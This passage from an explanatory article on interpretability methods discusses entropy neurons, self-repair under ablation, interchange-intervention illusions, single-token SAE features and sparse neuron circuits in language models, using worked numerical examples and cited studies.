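The two changes did not differ significantly for 100 random neurons. But for the six entropy neurons the researchers selected in GPT-2 Small, the change with the scale held fixed was much smaller than the total change, in some cases only a small fraction of it. They found similar neurons in several other families of models, with up to 7 billion parameters.

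If the label is right, ablating these neurons should change the entropy but rarely the top token. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating three of them in GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by over 3 per cent and changed the loss by only 0.1 per cent.

It is less clear how much these neurons explain about newer models. Training after pretraining often changes how confident a model is, but *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that largely the same entropy neurons exist before and after it, with similar weights. The paper suggests that the neurons therefore cannot explain the change in confidence. However, earlier layers could activate the same neurons more or less strongly even if the neurons' own weights stay similar. The paper's search also covered only neurons with large output weights. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that the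 entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller output weights than other neurons, so such a search could miss them.

### Describing a feature by its outputs

Researchers can also generate labels automatically from output weights. Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed two methods in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). One describes a feature using the tokens its direction promotes, and the other uses the tokens whose scores change most when researchers amplify the feature. They tested the descriptions separately on what activates a feature and on what the feature does to the output. Combining these methods with top-activating examples gave the best results on both tests.

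They also found that descriptions based on outputs were often more abstract than those based on inputs. Sometimes the two together suggested a meaning that neither did alone, which is a good reason to record both instead of choosing the one with the higher score.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use *transcoders*, which are similar to SAEs but learn to imitate a feedforward block's output from its input. Their WeightLens method writes a description from the weights in three steps:

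1. Find tokens whose match with the feature's input or output weights is far above that of other tokens.
2. Add the tokens that activate features in earlier layers with unusually strong connections to this one.
3. Run the model and keep only the input tokens that really activate the feature.

The last step checks only the input tokens. Golimblevskaia and colleagues acknowledge that the output tokens may be noisy and say they cannot validate them, so they make including them optional. The output half of a WeightLens description is therefore a hypothesis to test by ablation.

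Their other method, CircuitLens, uses real text to estimate how much the feature contributed to each token the model produced. The estimate includes paths through later layers, so it can detect effects that the output weights alone would not show. But the calculation treats attention and normalisation as fixed, so a feature that worked like an entropy neuron would seem to contribute very little, however much it changed the model's confidence.

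### Components that seem to compensate

An ablation can also make an important neuron look unimportant because later layers may compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another partly compensated by increasing its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) examined individual attention heads and found such self-repair in several models, though it was imperfect and noisy. One cause was a small set of neurons that normally erase part of what earlier components write.

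Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later components aren't responding to damage. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the logit of "true", and a later neuron always subtracts two fifths of whatever the earlier one adds. In the intact model, together they contribute 5 − 2 = 3. Ablating the earlier neuron removes both terms, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 5. The later neuron now subtracts nothing because the earlier one adds nothing, which makes it look as if the later neuron has repaired part of the damage.

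To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons gradually and measured the contribution E of later units:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is missing and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal. A unit with a negative γ opposes the signal. Of the 81 units, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at λ = ±½ well. If the units switched on only after damage, their contributions should have stayed level and then jumped.

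This is good evidence for steady opposition in these units. But the researchers chose units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the result may not explain every case of self-repair. Whatever the cause, researchers can guard against underestimating a neuron's effect by measuring it twice, once with the activations of later components allowed to change and once with them held at their original values.

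### Activations outside their normal range

The same scale shows how far an intervention takes a neuron from its usual values. For two matched prompts:

λ = (new activation − midpoint) / half the difference

In the earlier example, the activation was 3 for a plural subject and 1 for a singular one, so the midpoint is 2 and half the difference is 1. Replacing the activation with 1 gives λ = −1, a complete reversal. Replacing it with zero gives λ = −2, so this "removal" lowers the activation well below its value for a singular subject.

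Ahmad and colleagues found that the response followed a straight line only between −1 and 1, and levelled off beyond a complete reversal. An effect measured far outside the normal range may therefore be a poor guide to what the neuron does on ordinary text. This applies to tripling the activations of hallucination neurons, and even more to the steering that left Qwen repeating phrases about introspection. A researcher can reduce the problem by first recording the neuron's activations on relevant text, then including several interventions within the recorded range.

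### Directions that use a dormant pathway

Copying part of a model's state can produce the right answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) illustrates this with a network that has three hidden neurons. For an input x, the neurons have activations (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second activation plus the third, so it equals x. The first neuron has no connection to the output, and the second is always zero.

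Now take an input of 1 and copy from an input of 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally. Their activations add up to 1 in one run and 5 in the other. The swap therefore adds 2 to each:

before: (1, 0, 1) → output 1

after: (3, 2, 1) → output 2 × 2 + 1 = 5

The output changes exactly as it would if this direction stored the input, even though one of its two neurons affects nothing and the other now has a value it never takes on real inputs.

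Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and repeating the swap. In the example, this leaves only the second neuron, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears. Swapping the activation of one neuron avoids this illusion because the neuron always receives a value it has on a real input. The risk is greater for learned directions that combine many neurons.

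Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, identify a related warning sign, which is that copying part of a model's state has a larger effect than copying all of it. In one published study, copying a single learned direction for sentiment scored 109.8 per cent, while copying the whole state scored exactly 100. They show that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can exceed the whole only if the rest of the state moves the output in the opposite direction.

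Methods that learn a direction by rewarding large effects tend to find such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole state is therefore a useful check, but it would not detect the three-neuron illusion, where both give an output of 5.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

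A neuron might raise a logit by 2 on 60 per cent of prompts and lower it by 1 on the rest. The average effect is +0.8, which would support a label that is wrong for 40 per cent of prompts.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal forum note, describes two real cases. In the first, an SAE feature seemed important when a model had to work out which of two people received something. The test prompts mentioned the two names in either order, but the feature's activations showed that it was involved for only one order. In the second, steering a model towards a political belief raised the average score smoothly, but a significant share of individual examples moved in the opposite direction.

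Plotting the effect on each prompt would reveal both problems. The note recommends reporting the variance as well as the mean, but warns against splitting the prompts in many ways until one split gives a clear result. Lakretz and colleagues avoided this by building singular and plural sentences into the design. Removing the singular unit had only a small effect on their mixed set of natural sentences, so testing on that set alone would have missed the unit's role.

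### Features for a single token

In July 2026, Cho, Wu and colleagues reported one of the larger tests of this kind in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* In six models, they studied features that each correspond to one word and its variants. The obvious prediction is that removing the feature for "river" lowers the logit of "river".

The researchers selected features whose output direction closely matched one token's embedding. Wherever a feature fired, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream and measured the change in that token's logit. Each control was a random feature from the same SAE with an average activation within a factor of two of the chosen feature's. Removing the chosen features lowered their token's logit significantly more than removing the controls did in 178 of 208 layers across five models. In a sixth model, GPT-2 Small,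 the team tested only one layer.

This test risks being circular, because removing a vector that points towards a token's embedding could lower that token's logit almost automatically, particularly in models that use the same matrix to embed tokens and compute logits. Cho and colleagues therefore also compared the features with others that matched an embedding equally well. The difference remained significant in eight of the nine cases they checked.

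Many of the effects were small. Removing a feature for an ordinary noun lowered the noun's logit by an average of 0.063, which reduces its odds by about 6 per cent if the other logits stay the same. For numbers and digits, the average drop was 0.522, which reduces the odds by about 41 per cent. In most cases the model could evidently still predict the token without the feature, although Cho and colleagues call the features causally necessary.

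In Gemma-2-2B, features in the last quarter of the layers changed their token's logit about 13 times as much as those in the first quarter, or 30 times as much with a different SAE. Removing early features disrupted the layers that followed more than removing late ones did, so measuring only the final logit would underestimate what early features do.

The results also depended on the SAE's training. With the SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model, 96 to 98 per cent of tokens stayed near their previous rank after the ablation, compared with 62 to 71 per cent for the Gemma 2 models. Those models differ in many other ways, but Cho and colleagues also found differences between two types of SAE for the same Gemma models, using features for the same tokens. Features with the same label in different SAEs therefore need separate causal tests.

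### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* makes a strong case that small groups of neurons can be the right unit of analysis. Many researchers had concluded that neurons are the wrong unit because it is hard to change behaviour with just one, as in the swaps on GPT-2 XL. The paper looked for circuits, meaning subsets of a model's components that carry out a task, in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was verb agreement. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has".

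A circuit has to pass two tests. For *faithfulness*, the researchers replace every neuron outside the circuit with its mean activation and check whether the model still does the task. For *completeness*, they replace the neurons inside the circuit and check whether the ability disappears. They measure both on the same scale:

score = (result with some neurons ablated − result with all ablated) / (result with none ablated − result with all ablated)

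Suppose the correct verb's logit is 4 higher than the wrong verb's in the intact model, and the two are equal when every neuron is ablated. If the circuit alone gives a difference of 3.6, faithfulness is 0.9. If everything except the circuit gives a difference of 0.4, completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons came close to this, which is about as few units as the researchers needed with SAE features. They attribute the difference from earlier work partly to a better way of ranking neurons and partly to the choice of what to count as a neuron. Earlier comparisons used the numbers in a feedforward block's output vector, which gave circuits about 100 times larger. As with the "neurons" in the BERT study, no nonlinearity acts on those numbers separately. The circuits leave out the attention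 heads that bring information about the subject to the verb's position, so they are only part of the mechanism.

The researchers also tested labels for groups of neurons. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "state". They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a chosen factor. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, which fits the group's label. Steering the "state" group never changed the top answer, so this test did not support that label.

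The other five groups changed the answer in line with their labels. But the researchers chose a separate factor for each group, from −4 to 4, so some groups might appear to pass by chance. Steering random groups of the same size over the same range would show how often this happens.
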